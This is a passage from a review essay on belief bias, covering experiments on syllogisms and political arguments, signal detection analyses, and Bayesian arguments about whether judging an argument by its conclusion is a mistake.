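Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate these two explanations with 117 students in Sydney. Most earlier experiments had mixed believable and unbelievable conclusions, so a person with a different criterion for each would have had to switch between them from one problem to the next. Research on memory suggests that people often don't switch criteria this way, which favours the view that belief changes how strong an argument seems. Stephens and colleagues used a mixed set in their first experiment. In the second, they showed one group only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones.

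They reasoned that if believable arguments all seem stronger, people who see only believable arguments will get used to them and raise their criterion for acceptance, as a teacher with an able class might mark more strictly. The groups should then have similar acceptance rates. If people instead set a lower criterion for arguments whose conclusions they believe, the usual difference in acceptance should remain.

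| | Accepted valid | Accepted invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed set, believable | 83% | 56% |
| Mixed set, unbelievable | 71% | 37% |
| Believable only | 82% | 58% |
| Unbelievable only | 75% | 34% |

In *Belief bias is response bias*, a journal article on two experiments, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) concluded that people need less evidence to call an argument valid when they believe its conclusion.

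This is the best evidence so far for a shift in the criterion, but it depends on the assumption that each group based its criterion only on the arguments it was asked to judge. Both groups had started with four abstract practice problems, two valid and two invalid. If students set their criterion on these problems and then kept it, the results could also have occurred because believable arguments seemed stronger throughout. A version of the model based on perceived strength also fitted the data from the mixed set.

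The finding of equal discriminability also depends on the model. The simple formula gives a d' of about 0.7 for the group with believable conclusions and 1.1 for the group with unbelievable ones. Stephens and colleagues found no difference when they fitted a fuller model to the confidence ratings. In that model, people reach a verdict and then judge their confidence from a less exact memory of the argument. Their approach uses more of the data, but anyone who doubts the model has some reason to doubt the result.

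### Where belief does affect discriminability

The average result doesn't show how the effect of belief varies between people and between problems. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that belief affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. The effect was absent when people had to answer quickly and among people with low cognitive capacity. In both cases people probably do little careful reasoning, so there may have been none for belief to influence.

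The largest study in the meta-analysis supports the same conclusion. Of its participants, 182 had scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one such problem, 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, and the solver must work out how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets. The tempting answer is 5 days, but each worker takes 100 days to make a widget, so the correct answer is 100 days. Trippas and colleagues compared people who had solved at least one problem with those who had solved none.

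| Discriminability (d') | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one (111 people) | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Solved none (71 people) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The more reflective group reasoned clearly better about unbelievable conclusions than about believable ones, as mental models and selective processing theories predict. In the less reflective group, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. Transitive-chain theory, an older account in which unbelievable statements are harder to hold in mind, predicts such a reversal, but the estimates overlap too much to show that one occurred.

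Even with believable conclusions, the reflective group did better than the other group did with believable or unbelievable ones, so it would be misleading to say that belief made the reflective group reason badly. They may instead have made an extra effort with conclusions they doubted. Without neutral conclusions for comparison, we cannot tell from these figures whether belief lowers discriminability or disbelief raises it.

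Averages may also combine people who use different strategies. *When fast logic meets slow belief* suggests that some people answer by validity and others by belief, and that belief bias appears in the average when answering by belief is more common. Someone who relied on belief alone would accept every believable conclusion and reject every unbelievable one. Their d' would be 0 for both kinds of conclusion, and signal detection theory would describe them poorly because they would not be using the argument.

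Overall, the evidence suggests that belief bias in syllogisms is mainly a change in how readily people accept conclusions. The older theories probably describe a real effect, but mostly in people who are inclined to reason carefully, when they have a hard problem and enough time.

### What could correct each fault

A shifted criterion is easier to correct than impaired reasoning. If we know how lenient a judge is with believable conclusions, we can require more confidence before counting an acceptance, or show the judge the pattern so they can allow for it. In the experiment with the 85 and 15 per cent groups, people did change their criterion when told what to expect, and the 85 per cent group accepted about 30 percentage points more of the arguments. But Trippas and colleagues caution that people tend to shift their criteria less than an experimenter would like.

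If belief makes arguments seem stronger, adjusting the verdicts afterwards would work equally well, because the acceptance rates are the same. Telling the judge to be stricter might work less well, since the judge may think the argument meets a strict standard.

Adjusting the criterion can improve accuracy only up to a limit set by d'. With equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, the person in the worked example is right 57 per cent of the time when lenient and 67 per cent when strict. The best possible criterion, halfway between the two curves, would raise this to 69 per cent. With the d' of about 0.65 found in the meta-analysis, the best possible score is about 63 per cent. So even if belief bias affected only the criterion, removing it would leave people wrong on more than a third of these problems.

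Where belief reduces people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, adjusting their criterion for acceptance cannot make up the loss. Even with ideal criteria, the more reflective group would be right about 75 per cent of the time on unbelievable conclusions but only 68 per cent on believable ones. To close that gap, they would have to look for counterexamples to conclusions they already accept, or someone else would have to supply them.

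## Do people scrutinise everyday arguments less when they agree with them?

People usually rate an argument about politics or policy as weaker when they disagree with its conclusion. Researchers have found this with one-sentence arguments and with summaries of research studies. In some experiments, people also spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with and thought of more objections to them, but the evidence for this extra scrutiny is less consistent than the evidence for lower ratings.

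Results with syllogisms may not carry over to everyday arguments. *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (Wolfe and Kurby, 2016) cites a 2012 study by Thompson and Evans in which the people who showed the most belief bias on formal problems were not especially biased on informal ones. People also disagree about the conclusions of everyday arguments. These arguments have no logically correct verdict, so experimenters have to compare how people with different views rate the same material instead of counting errors.

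### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, asked 48 Stanford students to judge two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. They had chosen 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment, all with firm and consistent views, from 151 students who filled in a questionnaire. Each student read one study that found a deterrent effect and one that found none. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither side's evidence had the better method overall.

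The students first saw only the result of a study, then read how the researchers had done it, what critics had said and how the researchers had replied. Guess and Coppock (2020) adapted these materials for a replication. In one of their versions, the study compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, and in eight pairs the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate. Critics objected that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result, and the researchers replied that they had found the same pattern in seven of ten more pairs.

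The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from −8 to 8, from the original students and from 118 people who went through the same procedure online in 2014.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| How well conducted: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
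| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

In both years, each group rated the study that supported its view about two to four points higher than the other study. The opponents in 1979 rated even their own side's study close to zero. Neither experiment included people without a view, so we cannot tell whether readers were lenient with the study that supported their view, harsh with the other one, or both.

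The 1979 students also reported how far each study had changed their minds, and their answers hint at extra scrutiny. After seeing only the result of the study that found no deterrence, supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 0.7 points against it. After reading the details and the criticisms, they said the study had moved them 0.7 points in favour. They seem to have found something in the details that let them dismiss the result, although the experimenters had supplied the criticisms. This reversal did not appear in the replication, where supporters in 2014 hardly moved after seeing the result or after reading the details.

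The best-known claim from the 1979 study is that reading mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart. Supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points more against it. In four later studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found that people rated essays in line with their views, and they found self-reported polarisation on capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), called polarisation real but infrequent. The original design also had no control group, since every student read the same mixture of evidence. The biased ratings have replicated well but the polarisation has not, which suggests that people can give a low rating to a study they dislike and still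 shift their views towards its conclusion.

### Reading times and objections

Edwards and Smith tried to observe this scrutiny directly. In their first experiment, 54 students at the University of Michigan read 14 arguments, one for each side of seven issues such as hitting children and adoption by gay couples. They had given their opinions on these issues four to six weeks earlier, along with answers to dozens of other questions. The students rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 7, after being told that agreeing with a conclusion is not the same as finding the argument strong.

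On five of the seven issues, students rated the argument they disagreed with about half as strong as the one they agreed with. The two sides' arguments had almost the same average rating (3.53 and 3.57), so this was not because one side had better arguments. The students worked at their own pace, and on the same five issues they spent significantly longer on the argument they disagreed with.

Each student then had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. Students listed more thoughts when they disagreed with the conclusion, and the difference was clear on three issues. Most of the thoughts they listed when they disagreed were refutations. This suggests that people searched harder when they disagreed. Simply remembering more points for their own side would not explain the difference, because those points would come to mind as readily to support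 a conclusion they agreed with as to refute one they disagreed with.

The lists are weaker evidence about the ratings, because students wrote them after rating all the arguments and in response to the conclusion without its premise. They show which objections the students could find, but not that these objections had lowered the ratings. The reading times were measured while students read the arguments, but people may also read slowly because an argument is new to them, and the students had probably met their own side's arguments more often. Edwards and Smith chose familiar arguments to limit this problem but did not measure familiarity.

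The two issues that showed no effect were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. Students reported knowing less about these than about the other issues. Edwards and Smith suggest that the students therefore had less desire to undermine the arguments, but they may instead have been able to think of fewer objections.

In the second experiment, 85 students at Brown University judged a single argument against the death penalty. Edwards and Smith selected students with similar scores on a test of facts about capital punishment, so that differences in knowledge could not explain the results. Students who disagreed with the argument listed an average of 5.2 thoughts, and those who agreed listed 3.5. Among those who disagreed, students with strong feelings rated the argument lower and listed more refutations than students with equally extreme opinions but weaker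 feelings. They also repeated themselves more, so a long list of objections does not mean that someone has found many distinct faults. One student in the first experiment, for example, wrote that gay couples can provide as much care as heterosexual couples, then listed as a separate point that they can provide as much monitoring and money.

### Political knowledge

Taber and Lodge thought that such short, mild arguments would understate the bias. They took arguments about affirmative action and gun control from the publications of campaign groups and political parties, and edited them to be equally long and complex. They tested 126 students at Stony Brook University in one study and 136 in another. They told the students to set their feelings aside and to expect to explain the controversy to other students afterwards.

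Each student rated the eight arguments about one policy from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge subtracted the ratings of the opposing arguments from those of the supporting ones and rescaled the result to a 0–1 scale. They then estimated how much this balance differed between the strongest possible opponent and supporter of the policy, where a difference of 0 would mean that attitudes had no effect on the ratings. They also gave the students a 17-question politics quiz, with questions such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto, and compared the top and bottom thirds of scorers.

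| Effect of attitude on ratings | All students | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, study 1 | 0.42 | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Gun control, study 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Affirmative action, study 2 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Gun control, study 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

In three of the four comparisons, the most knowledgeable students were considerably more biased than the least knowledgeable, among whom the effect was not statistically significant. Taber and Lodge attribute this to people who know more about politics having more material for counterarguments. In the search task, too, the most knowledgeable students took 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from groups on their own side. However, each third contained only about 20 students per issue, and in the first gun control study the least knowledgeable were as biased as the most. These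 results are a reason not to assume that informed people judge political arguments more fairly, but they are too inconsistent to show that knowledge generally makes people judge less fairly.

The reading times followed a similar pattern. On average, students spent only one or two seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The most knowledgeable students and those with the strongest attitudes spent four to seven seconds longer, or 25 to 50 per cent. Students who knew little and had weak attitudes spent longer on the arguments they agreed with. In the second study, students also listed their thoughts on four arguments. They listed more thoughts about the ones they disagreed with, and nearly all were hostile, although some merely expressed dislike of the argument.

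Extra scrutiny of arguments people disagree with therefore seems to depend on how much they know and care about the issue, and it does not always appear. Wolfe and Kurby cite two experiments from 2013 with longer, one-sided texts, in which agreement rarely predicted how long people spent reading or how much they remembered.

### Telling relevant reasons from irrelevant ones

If people checked arguments more carefully when they rejected the conclusion, they might be better at telling good arguments from bad ones in those cases (higher discriminability). Wolfe and Kurby tested this with one-sentence arguments about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children and whether television violence causes real violence. Half the arguments gave a reason that supported the claim. For example, one argument was that spanking is ineffective because families who spank their children when young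 have to spank them just as often later. The other half gave an irrelevant reason. One of these was that television violence does not cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males.

Students who had already stated their beliefs judged 40 such arguments, mixed with 20 on other topics. They had to call each one "acceptable" if the reason supported the claim and "flawed" if it did not. The three experiments had 40, 118 and 173 participants.

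Discriminability did not differ significantly between arguments for claims the students believed and arguments for claims they rejected in any of the three experiments. The response criterion differed in all three, with students accepting reasons more readily for a claim they believed, whether or not the reasons were relevant. In the first and third experiments, the match between the student's belief and the side the argument took explained between 12 and 18 per cent of the variation in the criterion that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The second experiment measured belief on a continuous scale. The more firmly students believed that spanking works, the less they demanded of arguments in its favour (a correlation of −0.42) and the more they demanded of arguments against it (0.24). The corresponding correlations for television violence were weaker, at −0.30 and 0.14, and the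 correlation of 0.14 was not significant.

That experiment also included students without a strong view, who were not measurably better or worse at spotting irrelevant reasons than students with one. The meta-analysis of syllogisms found much the same result, but this experiment used a different kind of argument and beliefs that people actually dispute.

Wolfe and Kurby think that people scrutinise claims they disbelieve more closely, by applying a stricter criterion. But closer scrutiny should also have raised discriminability for those claims, and it did not. The objections in Edwards and Smith's experiments suggest how people could put in more effort without becoming more accurate. Someone who thinks of a reason why spanking works has an objection to every argument against it, good or bad, and may mark them all down by the same amount. Wolfe and Kurby did not measure reading times, so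 it is also possible that people spent no extra effort on such short arguments. The study covered only two topics, and an irrelevant reason is easier to define than most of the faults in a real political argument.

### Does belief matter more than quality?

In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025), Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann directly compared the effects of belief and argument quality in three experiments. Participants first rated eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the US, on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then read one argument for or against each claim and rated it on a six-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good".

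The good arguments summarised each side's case from an educational website that covers both sides. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes the evidence in these arguments as either statistical or causal. One argument cited the rate of gun homicides in the United States, 25 times the average of comparable rich countries, and another explained how emissions from heating, cars and factories warm the planet. The bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first two experiments, 49 people, mostly Democrats, compared the good and bad versions side by side to confirm that the good ones seemed better. Hahn's objection to choosing arguments by their popularity applies less here, because Deans-Browne and Singmann built the difference in evidence into the arguments before asking anyone's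 opinion.

Participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but in the first experiment their beliefs affected the ratings roughly three times as much as the quality of the arguments did. Stating their beliefs first might have led participants to think they should use them when rating, so in the second experiment half of them rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The order made no apparent difference.

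In a follow-up experiment, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers of 152 Americans to compare two kinds of bad argument. All the arguments were 75 words long. An appeal to authority for legal abortion rested mainly on Joe Biden's support for it. An inconsistent argument put evidence against its conclusion between two pieces of evidence in favour. In one, the claim that abortion treats human lives as disposable came between the claims that it is safe and that it protects women's control of their bodies, and the conclusion was that it should stay legal.

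On the six-point scale, people rated good arguments 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones 0.66 points higher than appeals to authority. Deans-Browne and colleagues were surprised that people minded inconsistency less than appeals to authority. They suggest that readers overlooked the contradiction because each piece of evidence was strong. Some readers may also have taken the middle sentences as a concession to the other side, though the arguments didn't present them that way.

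Each step on the belief scale changed an argument's rating by about a third of a point. Someone who thought a claim extremely false was six steps from someone who thought it extremely true, so their ratings of the same argument would differ by 1.95 points on average. The largest effect of argument quality was the 1.45-point difference between good arguments and appeals to authority.

This comparison depends on which beliefs and arguments are compared. If two people's beliefs are four steps apart instead of six, their ratings are expected to differ by 1.3 points, which is less than the effect of quality. The effect of quality would also have been larger if the poor arguments had been worse. The results show that two people with strongly opposed beliefs can differ more in their ratings of the same argument than either does in rating a good argument and a poor one, but they do not establish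 that belief outweighs quality in general.

The pattern has held up in further work. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, had 112 people judge good and inconsistent arguments, and found an effect of 1.2 points for belief and 0.68 for quality. These replications come from the same laboratory, but other researchers had already found something similar. Deans-Browne and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Stanovich and West in which people's ratings of short arguments were predicted better by their beliefs than by the arguments' quality, which eight philosophers had confirmed. Thompson and Evans later replicated that result.

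The 2025 follow-up also tested a possible cause, that a congenial argument brings supporting facts to mind, which the reader then credits to the argument. If so, people should later be more likely to think they had read congenial statements, including ones that were not in the argument. In a surprise memory test, good arguments showed no such effect, and inconsistent arguments showed only a slight one, too small to explain the difference in ratings.

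### Do people judge quality less well when they agree?

In both the 2024 experiment and the 2025 follow-up, agreement raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. If people had accepted arguments without examining them when they agreed with them, the gap between their ratings of good and bad ones should have been smaller, but neither study found that the gap depended on belief.

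An earlier analysis gave a different result. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, a 2023 conference abstract, Deans-Browne and Singmann reduced the six-point ratings to two categories and applied signal detection theory. They found that the stronger people's beliefs were, the better they told good arguments from bad ones. They had not expected this, because in research on syllogisms any difference usually favours conclusions that people disbelieve. The effect disappeared when they analysed the original ratings with a linear model.

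The two methods can give different results because signal detection theory gives more weight to differences near the ends of the scale. Suppose people with moderate beliefs accept 60 per cent of good arguments and 40 per cent of bad ones, while people with strong beliefs accept 95 and 75 per cent of the arguments on their own side. The difference is 20 percentage points for both groups, but d' is about 0.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second. An equal effect on the ratings can therefore look like better discrimination among people with strong beliefs. Deans-Browne and Singmann also think the models' different assumptions may explain the difference in results, and they leave open which method is right. Wolfe and Kurby, who used signal detection from the start, found no advantage for people with strong beliefs.

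### Matched evidence and partisan bias

The arguments on two sides of an issue usually differ in content, so people may prefer one because of something they know about its evidence. A stricter test presents the same evidence with a different conclusion. In their third experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann made the inconsistent arguments for the left and the right from essentially the same sentences in a different order. Hedrih reports that left-leaning and right-leaning people still preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics.

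*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 such matched experiments, with more than 18,000 American participants. Some experiments, like the one by Lord and colleagues, attached different findings to the same research method. Others changed who endorsed a proposal. In one by Cohen, people preferred a welfare policy when they read that their own party in Congress supported it. Ditto and colleagues left out Taber and Lodge's studies because the arguments for the two sides differed too much in content.

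The average correlation between political agreement and a favourable evaluation was 0.245. That corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is substantial but leaves most of the variation between people's ratings unexplained. The bias was almost the same among liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255), so these experiments do not support the view, often predicted by researchers, that conservatives would be more biased. The average also includes some experiments that measured approval of a policy or of a politician's behaviour rather than judgments of arguments.

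### Belief or motive?

None of these ratings alone shows that people marked an argument down because they wanted it to be wrong, since most of those people also believed its conclusion was false. Ditto and colleagues say that explanations based on prior belief are notoriously difficult to rule out. They consider such explanations less plausible when the evidence is closely matched and when people rate its quality instead of saying what they now believe. Even closely matched evidence can differ in an informative way. For example, a voter who trusts her party's judgment on welfare has some reason to think better of a policy it supports. There is a separate dispute about whether using prior beliefs in this way is a mistake.

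Edwards and Smith's second experiment comes closer to showing a motive, because people with strong feelings gave lower ratings than people with weaker feelings who held equally extreme opinions and knew about as much. But the experimenters did not assign the feelings, and the statistical evidence that feeling increased the effect of disagreement was marginal.

Studies of health give people a stake in a conclusion they have few prior beliefs about. Edwards and Smith describe an experiment by Kunda in which people read that caffeine is linked to a disease that only women get. Women found the argument weaker than men did. In another experiment, by Ditto and Lopez, people who believed they lacked an enzyme, and so had a higher risk of pancreatic disorders, were more likely to question the accuracy of the enzyme test. Long-held opinions do not easily explain these results, although people who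 feel healthy may also have reason to doubt an unfavourable test result. Such an experiment would be harder to run on abortion or gun control, because most people with a stake in the conclusion already have beliefs about it.

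## Is it a mistake to judge an argument by its conclusion?

Judging an argument by its conclusion is a mistake when someone has agreed to assume the premises and decide whether the conclusion follows, because whether it follows doesn't depend on whether we believe it. But people who read an argument about gun control or a new drug usually also want to know whether its premises are true and whether its author is trustworthy, and an unbelievable conclusion can be good evidence about both. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how far this excuses the low ratings people give to arguments they disagree with.

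### When an unbelievable conclusion counts against an argument

Many trick proofs start from ordinary facts of arithmetic and conclude that 1 equals 2. A mathematician who sees a new one knows before reading it that some step in the reasoning must be wrong, and has good reason to check it more suspiciously than a proof of something plausible.

The premises of most arguments are less than certain, so when a conclusion seems false, one of the premises may be false too. The English philosopher G. E. Moore used this point to answer sceptics about knowledge. A sceptic might argue that you cannot know you are not dreaming, that if you cannot know this you cannot know you have hands, and therefore that you do not know you have hands. Moore was more certain that he knew he had hands than he was of the sceptic's premises, so he concluded that a premise was false. If an argument is valid, we cannot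 consistently accept all its premises and reject its conclusion, but we still have to choose between accepting the conclusion and rejecting a premise.

If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false, so the chance that the conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the premises' chances of being false. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the conclusion of a valid two-premise argument is false must therefore give at least one premise at least a 49.5 per cent chance of being false. They can be right to doubt that premise without knowing what is wrong with it. However, someone who is wrongly certain that a conclusion is false can reject a true premise of a sound argument in the same way.

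Prior knowledge can also give people reason to doubt a source. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, repeats an example from Lord and colleagues, in which an oncologist dismisses news of a herbal cure for cancer. What oncologists know about cancer makes the news hard to trust, whether or not they want the cure to fail. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe a similar defence of political judgment, citing the philosopher Thomas Kelly among others. People usually have reasons for their political outlook, from experience and from arguments they have met. If those reasons are good, people can expect arguments against their outlook to contain more flaws than arguments for it. This would justify being more critical of opposing arguments, though not dismissing them altogether.

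Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, works through a case with numbers. Some people who doubt climate change have to judge whether a study is of high quality. They think that only 5 per cent of studies are. They also think that a high-quality study would have a 1 per cent chance of concluding that climate change is real, and a low-quality one a 95 per cent chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a study is of high quality if it concludes that climate change is real:

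> (0.01 × 0.05) ÷ (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0005

That is about one chance in 2,000. For a study that calls climate change a hoax, the same assumptions give a 51 per cent chance. These people are badly wrong about the climate, but their calculation is correct and doesn't depend on what they want to be true. Coppock adds that anyone would spend more effort criticising the first study than the second, so disconfirmation bias doesn't require a motive either.

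### How a low rating can go with a change of mind

Coppock's calculation concerns the quality of the study. To see how much people should change their belief in a conclusion when they distrust the argument for it, suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of a claim and meets a source that has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. Assume that a reliable source always argues for the truth and an unreliable one picks a side at random. This source argues against the claim, which could happen in three ways.

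| Claim | Source | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| False | Reliable | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| False | Unreliable, happens to argue against | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| True | Unreliable, happens to argue against | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 |

The three probabilities add up to 0.30. The source is reliable only in the first case, so the judge's trust in the source falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.17. The claim is true only in the last case, so the judge's belief in it falls to 0.225 ÷ 0.30, or 0.75. The next table adds the results for an argument in favour of the claim, and for a second judge who starts out 90 per cent sure that the claim is false.

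| | Believer's trust in source | Believer's belief in claim | Doubter's trust in source | Doubter's belief in claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any argument | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| After an argument against | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| After an argument in favour | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

An argument against the claim should make both judges less confident in it, because such an argument is three times as likely if the claim is false (0.75) as if it is true (0.25). Each judge should therefore divide the odds in favour of the claim by three, which takes the believer from 9:1 to 3:1 and the doubter from 1:9 to 1:27. An experimenter who asked only about the source would miss this shift, find the judges sharply divided, and might conclude that neither was open to the other side.

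That factor of three measures the argument's strength, and it is the same for both judges. They should disagree about whether the source is reliable but agree about how far the argument should move someone who has not yet heard it. A question such as "How good is this argument?" could be about either. When people with opposite views rate an argument differently on a scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", some of them may be rating the source or the likely truth of the premises, which would be reasonable.

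The judges in this example know nothing about the argument except which side it takes. A judge who can check the reasons depends less on the conclusion as a clue to how good those reasons are, so the defence of judging an argument by its conclusion is strongest for people who are least able to check.

### Where the defence fails

This defence does not excuse belief bias in syllogisms. The students in those experiments were told to assume the premises, and a source's reliability does not affect whether a conclusion follows. Moore would have rejected one of the premises about cigarettes, but he would not have denied that the conclusion followed from them. Accepting the roses argument is even harder to excuse, because knowing that roses are flowers is no reason to think that this particular argument proves it.

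People judging everyday arguments can easily count the same belief twice, by using it to discredit the source and then using the source's low credibility to protect the belief. The believer's 90 per cent confidence in the claim has already lowered trust in the source from 0.50 to 0.17. If the believer then decides that such an untrustworthy source deserves little attention, and recalculates the argument's effect with 0.17 in place of 0.50, belief in the claim falls only to 0.87 instead of 0.75.

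The same mistake makes people too easily persuaded by arguments for what they already believe. If the believer hears two independent sources, one on each side, the arguments should cancel out and leave belief at 0.90. A believer who counts the prior twice for both sources ends up at 0.97, and a doubter who does the same ends up at 0.03. Balanced evidence would then move their beliefs further apart, which is what Lord and colleagues thought had happened to their students. Taber and Lodge also reported polarisation, but Coppock objects that their participants could choose which arguments to read and tended to choose those for their own side. Recent experiments have rarely found polarisation, so people probably do not often make the mistake to this extent.

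A prior belief may also result from earlier bias. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that weighing new evidence against old is sensible only if we gathered the old evidence sensibly, and that people choose which sources to trust. In the example, two independent arguments in favour take someone from 50 per cent to 90. If that person had skipped two equally good arguments on the other side, the 90 per cent would be a product of what they chose to read, and the error would carry into later calculations even if those were done correctly.

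Coppock, who shows how ordinary biases could come from Bayesian reasoning, also warns against treating "Bayesian" as a synonym for "reasonable". Bayes' rule governs how beliefs fit together but puts almost no limit on which beliefs people start with. Someone who thinks the moon landings were a hoax can take film of a rocket launch as further evidence of it, because NASA would broadcast such film to support the lie. With suitable assumptions, any change of belief in either direction is consistent with the rule. Theorists have also built many formal models in which people follow the rule and still disagree, for instance because some of them have background information that changes how they read the evidence. So even if a Bayesian could have rated an argument as people did, we need a reason to think their assumptions were sensible before we call their rating reasonable.

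Hutmacher and colleagues describe a rival standard, under which people's ratings of a study's methods should not depend on whether they like the result. They argue that experiments can show whether people reason as Bayesians but not whether they should, and they ask researchers to state which standard they are using. The choice of standard matters less when the person judging a study can see its methods in full. A surprising result is a reason to suspect a hidden error or fraud, but it is a poor reason to call a design weak if the judge would have praised the same design had it produced the opposite result.

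### Do people move towards arguments they rate as weak?

If low ratings reflect sensible doubts about the source, people should still move a little towards arguments they dislike. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, measured ratings and changes of opinion among 124 students in San Diego. The students gave their opinions on six issues, including animal testing, assisted suicide and school uniforms. Each student then rated six arguments, of about 120 words each, on each of three of these issues. The arguments all favoured a policy on one issue, all opposed it on another, and were evenly split on the third.

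As usual, students rated arguments higher when they agreed with them, and it made no difference whether an argument appeared in a one-sided or a mixed set. But their opinions moved towards the policy after six arguments in favour, moved away from it after six against, and stayed about the same after a mixture. There was no sign that this depended on which side a student had started on. Opinions also drifted towards the middle of the scale on issues where students had read nothing, so the evidence for persuasion is the difference in opinion change between the sets of arguments.

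The higher students rated an argument, the further they moved towards its conclusion, whatever they had thought at first. This is what would happen if people gave less weight to arguments they found weak. It does not show that they gave each argument the right weight, because nobody knows how much six short arguments about school uniforms should change a person's mind.

Larger experiments have found that views shift in the same direction. Guess and Coppock gave people information for or against gun control, a higher minimum wage or capital punishment, and compared their views with those of people who had read or watched something else or nothing. Of 24 estimated effects on people with different starting views, 23 were in the direction of the information, though only 11 were statistically significant. In the gun control study, run within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, preferences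 about specific policies hardly changed.

In the capital punishment experiment, some people read two studies in which the death penalty appeared to reduce crime, and others read two in which it appeared to increase crime. Belief in deterrence differed between these groups by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the penalty itself differed less, by 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. Other participants read one study on each side, and they tended to rate the one that agreed with their view more highly. Guess and Coppock caution that a few individuals may have moved against the evidence without this showing in the averages.

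Coppock thinks journalists and researchers confuse disliking an argument with being unmoved by it. In an experiment by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, Democrats and Republicans read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Both groups became more favourable to the tax, by half a point to one point on a seven-point scale, and so did Democrats and Republicans in a separate sample of policy professionals. Persuasive effects are usually smaller, around 5 percentage points, and only a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

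Perhaps people in these experiments did not care enough about the issues to resist. Velez trained at Stony Brook, where Taber and Lodge developed their theory, and he explains in *The Fairest Test* that he wanted to give that theory the most generous test possible. Velez and Liu (2024) therefore asked each participant in *Confronting Core Issues* to name a political issue they cared about deeply, and had the language model GPT-3 write arguments for and against that person's position.

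In the first of their five experiments, the 1,782 participants included in the analysis wrote down their thoughts on four arguments. About 25 per cent of the comments were disparaging when the arguments opposed the person's position, compared with 9 per cent when they supported it. People also spent about 5 per cent less time on the supporting arguments. Reading opposing arguments did not measurably strengthen people's positions, even among those the experimenters had encouraged to think about the arguments in terms of their existing beliefs. It did not clearly weaken their positions either. Participants began with an average certainty of 97 out of 100, which left little room for an increase, so this experiment alone is weak evidence against polarisation.

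The later experiments are more informative. In the third experiment, a full paragraph of civil disagreement somewhat weakened people's positions. In the fourth and fifth, Velez and Liu used new measures that left more room for positions to harden, and the model wrote some arguments that harshly attacked the participant's view. The harsh arguments made people's positions more extreme in both experiments, while the milder arguments in the fifth did not. People can evidently criticise an argument against something they care about without becoming more convinced that they were right, unless the argument is insulting.

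### Telling motive from prior belief

The effect of insults suggests that something besides prior belief affects people's judgments, but ratings alone cannot show what it is, because people's wishes and beliefs usually coincide. Hutmacher and colleagues call this an observational equivalence problem, meaning that two explanations predict the same observations. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, who described the problem in 2020, concluded that the usual experiments could not show an effect of motives, not that motives have no effect.

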